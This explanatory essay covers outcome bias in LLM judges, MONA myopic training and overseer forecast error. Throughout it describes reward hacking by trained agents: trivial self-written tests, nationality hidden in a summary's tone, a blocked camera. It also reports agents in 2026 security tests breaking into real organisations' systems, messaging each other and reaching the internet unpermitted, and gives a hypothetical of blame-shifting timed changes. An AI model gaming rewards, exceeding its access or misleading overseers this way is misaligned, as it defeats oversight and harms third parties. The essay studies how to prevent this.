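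When people already know the result, it can help to consider the decision maker's reasons first. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and others found in 2016 that drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before they rated the decision reduced outcome bias. Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time.

### Language models as judges

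Developers increasingly use language models to rate the work of other models, and results can influence these judges too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases. A judge with this bias ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final answer is correct.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how learning the result affects a judge. AI agents wrote tests meant to detect known bugs in Python programs. Language models then read 1,255 logs and rated the quality of the agents' work. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the final check of whether the test failed because of the bug, passed once the bug was fixed, and still failed after an unrelated change to the program.

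Yan and colleagues took pairs of tests, one that passed this check and one that did not, and calculated how often the judge rated the better test higher. Guessing would give 50%. The largest judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 73% of the time from the log alone, and 83% of the time when its input also included whether the test had run and whether it had failed on the faulty program.

A development team already knows the result, so it gains little from telling the judge. When Yan and colleagues combined the judge's ratings with the visible result and the cost of each run, the informed ratings improved the prediction by 5.6 percentage points and the uninformed ones by 5.0. Most of the apparent gain from informing the judge therefore came from the judge repeating the result. A judge that doesn't know the result also gives the team a rating of the work that is separate from the result.

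The experiment does not isolate outcome bias, because the visible result was real evidence. Only tests that failed on the faulty program could pass the final check. Isolating the bias would require a result determined by chance.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how the result of a good decision affected 11 recent models' later choices, rather than their ratings of the decision. Each of 256 invented scenarios described a routine task and two tools, with a log of several hundred runs showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. In the most recent run, an agent had used the better tool, and Nakayashiki set whether that run succeeded or failed. The model wrote a lesson from the run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool for the next run.

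After a chance failure, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. Among the models, Qwen 3.8 Max switched to the worse tool in 39% of cases after a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Here too, some of the effect may be sensible inference, since a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken. In half of the scenarios, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in the scenarios without that statement, where it may have been partly justified, and about 4 points in the scenarios with it, where it was clearly a mistake.

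Nakayashiki's models had followed a published procedure that gives different instructions after a success and after a failure. After a failure, the model is asked for ways to recover, which may encourage it to recommend a change even when none is needed. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions after both results, and allowing the model to answer that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither remedy made a clear difference for one of the models, Mistral Large 4.

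Language models may also have hindsight bias. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and others in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did, though those models are now old. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that telling a model to ignore a result is different from withholding it. A developer can leave the result out of what a model reads, but it is much harder to keep it from a colleague who worked on fixing the outage.

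### Reviewing an agent's log

Suppose an agent renamed a database field and the payment service went down. Once the service is running again, the team can give the log up to the moment of the change to a reviewer who has not heard about the outage. The reviewer rates the decision and lists what else the agent should have checked. *Counsel* (2026) describes a similar procedure for language-model judges, which rate each of an agent's steps using only the information the agent had at that step.

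The reviewer can mark a skipped search as a fault without knowing about the outage. But a reviewer who receives only logs from incidents will guess that something went wrong. The team can avoid this by mixing in logs of similar changes that caused no trouble, which would also help it find careless work that happened to succeed. Baron and Hershey remark that we rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. With the figures used earlier, a rename without a search breaks the service 10.9% of the time, so a team that reviews only outages would miss about nine in ten of the agent's skipped searches.

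Whoever prepares the log probably knows about the outage and can reveal it unintentionally, as the informed writer may have done in Jenkins and Cardei's experiment. Following a fixed rule, such as including everything up to the agent's command and nothing after it, gives them fewer chances to do this than writing a summary does.

The team can then tell the reviewer what happened and look for the cause together. If the cause is an old script that no search could have found, they should add a check for it, but they have no reason to change the rating.

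## How is an agent trained on an overseer's predictions, and what do errors in them cost?

A team can keep results from influencing its ratings by recording each rating before the results are in. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) builds this into training by using approval based on an action's predicted results as the reward.

### Two objectives

In Farquhar and colleagues' Camera Dropbox experiment, a simulated agent moves around a 16-square grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

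Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, in each state s, the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for one step, s₁ and a₁ are the next state and action, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose γ is 1, pushing in one box takes 6 steps, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 15. The honest route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points, and the other earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. Training therefore favours a first step towards the camera, although that step earns nothing by itself.

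MONA leaves out all the later rewards and adds the overseer's forecast instead:

I(s, a) + A(s, a)

I is the reward that the action earns immediately. A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Suppose the overseer expects the agent to push one box into the hole. After a step towards the hole, five steps remain, so the approval is 0.95 and the total is 0.94. After a step in the wrong direction, seven remain and the total is 0.92, so the agent learns to head for the hole. It would learn to block the camera only if the overseer thought that was a good idea.

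The optimisation is myopic, meaning that it counts only the approval for the current step. The agent can still learn to finish long tasks, because the overseer bases that approval on the step's predicted later effects.

Farquhar and colleagues explain why this removes the incentive for multi-step hacks using a diagram with arrows from an action to everything it affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. In MONA, they end at the current step's reward and approval, so the step that sets up a hack gets no credit for what the hack earns later.

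The agent can still gain approval by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, an agent that has to write a program to pass certain tests can write one that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

The researchers compared the two methods on the coding task described at the start, in which a language model writes tests and then a program. Both kinds of agent received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the program back to the test-writing step. When asked to sort a list of numbers after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary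 agents scored higher than the MONA agents on their own tests and lower on a hidden set of good tests.

The model could already code well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left it room to improve. They think this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways.

### Approval-directed agents

MONA has much the same aim as approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. He imagined a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Since an action has to look good to both of them, the quality of the decisions depends on the less able of the two.

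Christiano expected this design to fail gently. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless assistant. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may work hard to achieve it and hide that it is doing so.

However, an overseer's ratings have to reflect how much better or worse each action is, as well as which one is best. In Christiano's example, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that, as far as Arthur can tell, has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Suppose that Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a detour and −100 for a collapse. Crossing then has an expected rating of −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. Grading the doctor Jill by how often she picked the best possible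 drug would have the same flaw as Hugh's first set of ratings.

Christiano described how an agent would make decisions. MONA is a way of training an agent, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will reason as Arthur does.

### Who makes the forecast

An overseer can arrive at an approval in several ways, and Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Where the approval comes from | What the agent can learn | Main weakness |
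|---|---|---|
| The overseer plans the rest of the task and asks whether the action would help | Steps in plans the overseer could carry out | Rules out plans the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Plans the overseer can understand | The overseer may misjudge them |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Plans the forecaster can understand | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention that it is a hack |
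| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | First steps that help the overseer to score well | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Anything that scores well in the simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Anything ordinary reinforcement learning can teach | Allows every hack that ordinary reinforcement learning does |

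The more the approval depends on what happens after the action, the more the agent can learn things the overseer did not think of, good or bad. Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, since judging a plan is usually easier than making and executing one. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments with language models. They support the order of the list mostly by argument and leave testing it to others, apart from one experiment on loan applications.

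### When results set the approval

In the Loan Application experiment, a language model first summarised an application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

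The ordinarily trained agents scored higher than that without mentioning nationality. They had learned to describe the finances of English applicants in a more negative tone, and to read that tone when making the decision. These agents did much worse when the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationality made little difference.

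The researchers then kept the myopic training but based the approval on results. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer learning, let the copy make the decision, and used the decision's score as the approval for the summary. The agent began to hint at nationality again, because hints led the copy to make decisions that scored well. So myopic training does not prevent this kind of hacking if the approval comes from the flawed score.

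In another run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agents still hid nationality in the tone, probably because the model tended not to mention it even before training. So the penalty seems to have had little effect, which makes the experiment better evidence for short-sighted training than for the value of a good forecast.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite approach, in which the rater sees a simulated result before giving a rating. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Someone who rates shopping advice straight after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can get better ratings by making that guess too optimistic.

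They trained two small language models as shop assistants, using a larger one to play the customer, judge the conversations and simulate what happened next. Each customer had a requirement and could buy one of three products or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. Shopping was one of three tasks. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the models on 1,200 new cases.

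With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training but the average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated results, both rose and the average score ended above zero. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said two of them had it, while the other correctly said none did. Liang and colleagues also report that people in an online study were more satisfied and made better purchases with the assistant trained on simulated results.

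Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the assistant's incentive to mislead. If the simulator predicts the outcome of a purchase without using what the assistant said about the product, its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. But large mistakes could still teach the assistant to give bad advice.

Farquhar and colleagues object that this method deals with flattery, a single-step hack, but still lets the agent learn hacks that take several steps, as in their loan experiment. The two experiments are compatible because their results measured different things. In the shop, the simulated result showed whether the customer got a suitable product, which is what the designers cared about. In the loan task, a good result meant matching biased decisions. Seeing results improves a rater's judgment if they are a good measure of success, and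 worsens it if the agent can produce good results in a way nobody wants.

### Errors in the forecast

Farquhar and colleagues prove that short-sighted training does not reduce an agent's performance if the forecasts are perfect. If the approval for each action equals the expected future reward under the best possible behaviour, the MONA agent behaves optimally. If the approval equals the expected reward when an expert completes the task, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A MONA agent can therefore outperform the people who train it, unlike an agent that only imitates them.

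These forecasts are expected values, so the proofs also cover tasks that involve chance. For example, an overseer who rates software changes has to know how often unrelated outages happen but doesn't have to predict which changes they will coincide with. But a forecaster error could cause the agent to learn something wrong.

The Camera Dropbox experiment tests the effect of such errors. The researchers calculated the exact value of every state for an agent that pushes in one box and stops. They added random errors drawn from a bell curve to these values and used the result as the approval. They also varied the horizon, which is how many steps of reward the training counts. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon as long as the episode is ordinary reinforcement learning.

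With perfect approval, the agent trained with a one-step horizon put one box in the hole, as intended. As errors in the approval grew, the agent failed more often and needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, though, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent usually did the task without hacking.

A rough calculation shows why noise does so much damage at a one-step horizon. In the earlier example, a step towards the hole was worth only 0.02 points more than a step in the wrong direction. If each approval has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the worse step gets the higher total about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest that the researchers compared directly with no approval, this rises to about 49%, which is close to chance. With a longer horizon, the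 full point for the box counts directly, so small errors matter less.

A bad forecast can be worse for safety than no forecast. The agent was better at avoiding the hack with no approval than with very noisy approval, although without approval it needed a longer horizon to learn the task. The random errors presumably favoured moves towards the camera in some states.

The added noise represents only forecaster error. The researchers had already calculated the correct value of every state in the grid, and the noise makes the overseer's estimates wrong. The paper mentions only one chance event in the grid, the random starting position, which is set before the agent's first move. After that, an overseer who knows the rules can work out what any series of moves will lead to. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when even the best forecaster can't know how an action will turn out.

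The loan experiment doesn't test intrinsic unpredictability either. The researchers reversed 30% of the decisions at random, but they then assigned nationalities to match, so anyone who knows the nationality can identify the reversed decisions. The uncertainty is irreducible only for a judge who follows the rule against using nationality.

Nobody can calculate the exact value of every action, so developers would probably train a model to give the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the same grid. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

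| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes with intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

For ordinary training and exact approval, Heath analysed data that the original team had released and did not repeat the full training. The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also seldom did the task. It had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of the settings also had only one run. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether learned approval would prevent hacking in an agent that had learned the task.

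The method also seems to lose one advantage of MONA. Someone has to know which past episodes contained hacks to train a model that recognises them, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't tell.

### Good moves that look bad

The drawback that Farquhar and colleagues emphasise most is the loss of good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognise. They write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces such a move whenever it helps to win, even if nobody understands why.

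Go has a perfectly specified reward because the rules determine who wins, so there was no reason to give up Move 37. For tasks with a less reliable score, a surprising strategy that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and MONA discourages both. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable AI systems than those of the time, and for special cases in which even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not otherwise recommend it for the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and correct.

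The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that the drawbacks of myopic training are too great. A supervisor who rewards good results only has to recognise them, and the agent works out which actions led there. To approve each action in advance, the supervisor has to understand why it will work, and may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. Ngo thought training AlphaGo this way would have delayed it by years or decades. He also pointed out that we can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts than by reading the draft.

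Ngo doubted that anyone gains safety in return. For any approval M, he gave a reward that makes an ordinarily trained agent prefer the same actions:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

The equivalent reward for a step is its approval minus the highest approval available at the next step. In the grid example, M is the total of immediate reward and approval. M is 0.94 for the first step towards the hole and 0.95 for the next, so the equivalent reward is −0.01, which is the penalty for taking a step. Over the whole route, this calculation gives the reward the designers should have written: −0.01 per step, 1 point for the first box, and nothing for a second box if the overseer sees no value in it.

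Ngo concluded that both kinds of training favour the same kind of thinking. An agent that has to choose actions with good long-term prospects will probably learn to plan ahead, even if its training is short-sighted.

He is right about the mathematics, but the formula doesn't help designers who don't know they have written the wrong reward. Defenders of myopic training reply that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they judge individual actions than when they specify a reward for results. For example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because that earned points. Anyone approving its actions one at a time would probably have stopped it. Ngo answered that a supervisor who watches that closely could also correct an ordinary reward.

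The MONA experiments provide some evidence against Ngo's view, since the two kinds of agent received the same rewards and only the ordinarily trained ones learned the multi-step hacks. But they don't answer his objection about cost, because neither experiment had an overseer judging an agent much more capable than itself. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. In the coding task, the model that judged the tests was the same one that the agents started from.

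Ngo also argued that an overseer who forecasts well enough to train a capable agent can be manipulated through the forecast. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the complete novel contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest, reads the predicted propaganda and is persuaded by it, and so approves of the first paragraph a little more than they otherwise would. Ngo thought that predictions too vague to reproduce the propaganda would also be too vague for training an agent to build a rocket, which depends on having exactly the right nuts and bolts months later.

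This argument probably overstates how much the overseer must forecast. An engineer can approve an order for bolts because they meet the specification, without predicting where each bolt will go. Ngo also considered letting the supervisor watch the whole task before rating each action, and accepted that this would make manipulation easier. The loan experiment supports that concern, since the hacking returned once approval depended on how the rest of the task turned out.

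## Which limit binds an overseer who judges single actions?

An engineer who approves an order for bolts foresees only a small part of what the order will lead to. The agent that placed the order may foresee more of it, and nobody can yet foresee the rest. These two gaps in the engineer's foresight affect training very differently.

### Dividing up a result

Suppose an agent proposes hundreds of software changes, and the team later works out how many hours each one saved or lost. Let V be the hours a change actually saved, O the overseer's forecast of V, and A the agent's forecast. Then

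V = O + (A − O) + (V − A)

The parts are what the overseer foresees, what the agent foresees beyond that, and what neither foresees. Under certain conditions, their variances add up to the variance of V:

Var(V) = Var(O) + Var(A − O) + Var(V − A)

Both forecasters have to be calibrated, meaning that changes they expect to save 5 hours save 5 hours on average. The agent also has to know everything the overseer knows and use it well. If the agent's errors, V − A, tended to be positive when either forecast was high, it could have done better by forecasting higher in those cases. An agent that uses all its information leaves no such pattern, so V − A is uncorrelated with both O and A. Calibration also makes the overseer's error, V − O, uncorrelated with O. The middle part, A − O, is the difference between the two errors, so it is uncorrelated with O too. Because the parts are uncorrelated, their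 variances add. This is the earlier division of a score into chance and forecaster error, with the agent in place of the best-informed forecaster.

Say the hours saved have a variance of 100, so a typical change differs from the average by about 10 hours. The overseer can foresee 20% of that variance, the agent can foresee another 10%, and neither can foresee the rest. An overseer who knew everything the agent knows would still explain only 30%, and their typical error would fall only from 8.9 hours to 8.4, so explaining 20% is a better result than it looks.

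Suppose a second overseer also explains 20%, but the agent foresees another 70%, leaving 10% to chance. The two overseers are equally accurate against outcomes, although the second misses far more of what someone could have known. If the values follow a bell curve and each overseer picks the best-looking of three changes, both picks save about 3.8 hours more than an average change. With the agent's knowledge, the first overseer's pick would save 4.6 hours more than average and the second's 8.0. Accuracy against outcomes is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Comparing the overseer's forecasts with the best forecasts anyone could have made at the time is more informative.

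Agents often lack something the overseer knows, such as a customer's plan to leave next month. If the overseer foresees only the 20% and the agent only the 10%, the three variances are 20, 30 and 90. They total 140 instead of 100 because the overseer's knowledge now counts in all three. The agent explains less than the overseer but still knows something the overseer doesn't. To make the variances add up to 100 again, one has to replace A with a forecast based on their combined knowledge.

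Poor calibration also distorts the score. If the overseer in the first example always made forecasts twice as far from the average as their information supports, they would score no better than someone who forecast the average every time. But they would still rank the changes in the same order as if they were well calibrated, and pick the same one out of three.

### What training can exploit

With foresight-based approval, the overseer sets the reward before the change ships, so the reward doesn't include the 70% that nobody foresaw, whereas a reward based on results would. Luck can still affect approval indirectly, for example if last week's outage makes the overseer wary of a sound change.

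An agent can't plan around an event it can't foresee. If a power supply is as likely to fail after one change as after another, neither change earns more reward on average. But training on results can reinforce a strategy that nobody foresaw, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 or a reward hack. Approval given in advance reinforces such a strategy only if the overseer sees a reason for it.

The overseer's own mistakes affect the reward. Training makes highly approved actions more common whether they are good or merely overrated, even if the agent doesn't know which they are. More data may not correct this, because an overseer who wrongly believes that an old library is safe will overrate every change that uses it, whereas bad luck affects different changes each time.

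The problem grows when there are many actions to choose from. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overrated, because a favourable error probably helped make its estimate the highest. If three options are all worth nothing and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overestimate is smaller when the options differ in true value. According to *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and that option is the best of the three 73% of the time. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22.

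*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the same effect in language models that try out changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best:

overrating = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the options. The factor κ is the average highest value among random draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per option. Suppose the expected values of an agent's possible actions have a standard deviation of 3 hours around zero, and the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 4 hours. Then σ is 5 hours and h² is 0.36.

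| Actions compared | Overseer's estimate for the best-looking one (hours) | Its real expected value | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |

The real value rises too, so with errors like these a wider search still helps, though the result falls short of what the overseer expects. A wider search can do harm if the overseer badly misjudges some rare kind of action. Suppose one action in a thousand loses 10 hours but looks as if it would save 20. Such an action turns up in 0.3% of searches among three actions and 63% of searches among 1,000, and when it does, it nearly always looks the best.

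Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge, which moves unreliable estimates towards the average. In the table's example, the overseer would multiply every estimate by 0.36. This removes the expected disappointment but leaves the actions' order unchanged, so training still favours the same ones. The order changes only if the overseer knows which actions they understand poorly. For example, an estimate of 10 hours with the usual error shrinks to 3.6 hours, while an estimate of 7 hours with an error of only 1 hour shrinks to 6.3 and ranks higher.

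An overseer with a good record on past actions can still be subject to the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that a model can be accurate, calibrated and evaluated on separate data, yet still predict gains that aren't real for the policies people choose with it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that modern methods greatly worsen the problem because they search among complicated policies. Training an agent is also a wide search, and it may produce actions unlike those used to check the overseer's judgment.

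Even a choice between approving and rejecting one action has this problem. Suppose an action loses 10 hours and the overseer's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10 hours. The overseer will think the action worthwhile 16% of the time, and in those cases will overrate it by about 15 hours on average. If the agent can submit slightly different versions to ten independent reviewers, the chance that at least one approves is 82%.

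### Better measurements and later reactions

The 70% in the example is unforeseeable only to this overseer and this agent with their current measurements. An agent that can read the voltage on a power supply might predict its failure a day ahead. If such readings made 30 of those 70 percentage points foreseeable to the agent, it would explain 60% of outcomes, while the overseer would still explain only 20%. Choosing the best of three changes with the agent's knowledge would then save 6.6 hours instead of 4.6, while the overseer's choice would still save 3.8. Relying on the overseer's foresight would therefore give up 2.8 hours of savings, up from 0.8.

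Better measurements would not necessarily give the agent a new way to cheat. Suppose the agent ships a careless change just before a power failure it predicts, so that the team blames the power supply. If the team rewards results and corrects them for bad luck, the trick works. With foresight-based approval, the overseer has already set the reward before the failure, so blaming the power supply can't raise it. Better measurements do help the agent cheat if they help it predict what the overseer will overlook. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method only removes an incentive that training would create. An agent that acquired a bad habit elsewhere could still use what it knows.

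An agent may also be able to steer a system that nobody can predict. Lorenz's doubling rule is a simple example. Under that rule, a value of exactly two thirds stays the same, but any small difference from two thirds doubles at the next step. Suppose someone can nudge the value by up to 0.02 at each step. They wait until the value comes within 0.01 of two thirds, which takes about 100 steps on average. The difference would then double to at most 0.02, so a nudge can cancel it, and the same works at every later step. They never have to forecast more than one step ahead. With nudges a tenth as large, the wait is about ten times as long.

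Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, gave a general method for holding a chaotic system on a repeating cycle of the controller's choice. Such a system keeps passing close to repeating cycles without staying on any of them, but small, well-timed adjustments can keep it on one. The method doesn't require the system's equations, because the controller can use past measurements to find the cycles and learn how the system moves near them. In their simulations, random noise occasionally pushed the system off its cycle, and it moved chaotically until the controller could capture it again.

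An overseer deciding whether to give an agent permanent access to the company's server settings has to predict what load the agent would aim for, because an agent that can change the settings every minute might be able to hold the load at a chosen level. The overseer therefore shouldn't grant access on the grounds that nobody can predict tomorrow's load.

If each adjustment needs its own approval, training doesn't reward the agent for where the whole series ends. But an overseer may still approve a hundred adjustments that each look harmless. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. However, the combined effect of very small steps is hard to see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each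 request to the agent's earlier actions and their cumulative consequences.

### Rare harms and added uncertainty

A harm can be foreseeable even if its timing is random. Suppose half of an agent's proposals would delete the only backup of a database, and each deletion carries a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000 hours of work, an expected loss of 100 hours. Nobody knows which disks will fail, but an overseer who checks for backups can reject every such proposal. Even perfect predictions of each proposal's expected loss would explain only 0.05% of the variance in outcomes, because almost all of it depends on which disks fail.

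Rewarding results would be a poor way to teach an agent not to delete backups, since 999 deletions in 1,000 would do no visible harm. Judging each deletion by its foreseeable risk works better, but only if the overseer's estimate of that risk is roughly right, and experience provides little evidence about rare events. Even after 1,000 deletions without a loss, the risk could be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean an expected loss of 300 hours per deletion. Restricting the agent in advance is one way to avoid estimating the risk of each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 50.5% of the software practitioners surveyed reported setting up guardrails of this kind.

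Some actions also make the future harder to predict. If an overseer lets a group of agents exchange messages, or lets one of them switch off a log, later actions become harder to judge. An expected-value calculation can include this drawback, but an overseer who treats unpredictability as fixed will miss it.

For example, suppose a change has a 10% chance of failing, saves 100 hours if it works and loses 500 if it fails. Releasing it to every customer at once has an expected value of 40 hours. If the team first tries it on 1% of customers and stops if it fails, a failure loses only 5 hours and the expected value rises to about 90, ignoring the delay. An action that prevents such trials or hides their results removes most of that advantage.

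An agent trained on results might gain by making its later actions harder to judge, but a MONA agent would not, because approvals of later actions don't count toward the reward for its current one.

### How well people judge agents' actions

Recent experiments suggest that people miss many problems they could have found. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct. In others it had either a fault that made the checks fail or a silent fault that didn't. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the fault.

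The silent faults were already in the code, so missing them was forecaster error. The participants were also judging finished work, which should be easier than predicting what a change will do.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people received permission requests for actions that overstepped the agent's task. They approved 40% and 46% of these requests in two conditions, and 67% in a third, where people used permission policies they had written themselves. The 67% covers only the actions that their policies referred to them, so it doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. Some people may also have understood the action and not minded, so an approval isn't necessarily a failed forecast.

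Watching an agent continuously is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising agents that operated websites often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which gave some protection against manipulative designs. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

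Overseers rarely rely only on judging single actions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, and reviewed its work afterwards. A developer who misses a fault when approving a change may still catch it later and undo the damage if it is reversible.

Agents can also fail to act on what they have seen. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents on tasks where one page contains a fact that makes the final action harmful. When the task required visiting that page, agents using a DeepSeek model reached it before the decision in every run, but they still took the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. These agents could have foreseen the harm from what had already appeared on the screen.

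An agent may also behave differently each time it attempts a task, which limits how well anyone can judge it before it starts. There are few direct measurements of this, but *SEAM* gives an indication. When the relevant fact was in an email that the task did not require opening, one agent opened the email in 48% of runs. It took the harmful action in 14% of the runs where it opened the email and 88% of the runs where it didn't.

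That makes about 52% of all runs harmful, so a forecast made before a run could hardly beat a coin toss if the runs were otherwise alike. Whether the agent opened the email accounts for about 55% of the variation, and someone watching the run would know this before the harm occurred. The agent may have been more careful in other ways in the runs where it opened the email, so reading it may not have prevented the harm.

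### Two incidents in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left them with access, and neither company knew.

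OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer series of events. Starting in May, agents in training left one another messages on a shared software service and found ways to reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents or internet access for many of their tasks. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, while looking for solutions to their tasks.

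| Consequence | Who could have foreseen it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models could reach the internet | Anthropic and Irregular, by checking the connections before the tests | Forecaster error |
| A harmful package that Claude published could damage real systems | The agent, which noted the danger early in its reasoning | The agent's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation |
| One particular security company would install that package | Probably nobody involved | Close to intrinsic unpredictability at that level of detail |
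| OpenAI's agents would keep exchanging messages and seeking internet access | People at OpenAI, after a team saw both in late May | Forecaster error, because the incident leaders did not know what the team had seen |
| Agents would exploit particular flaws that nobody yet knew about | The agents, once they had found the flaws | The overseer's smaller information set |
| Agents would break into Hugging Face in mid-July | Probably nobody in May, but monitoring could have raised an alarm a day before | Lead time, then forecaster error |

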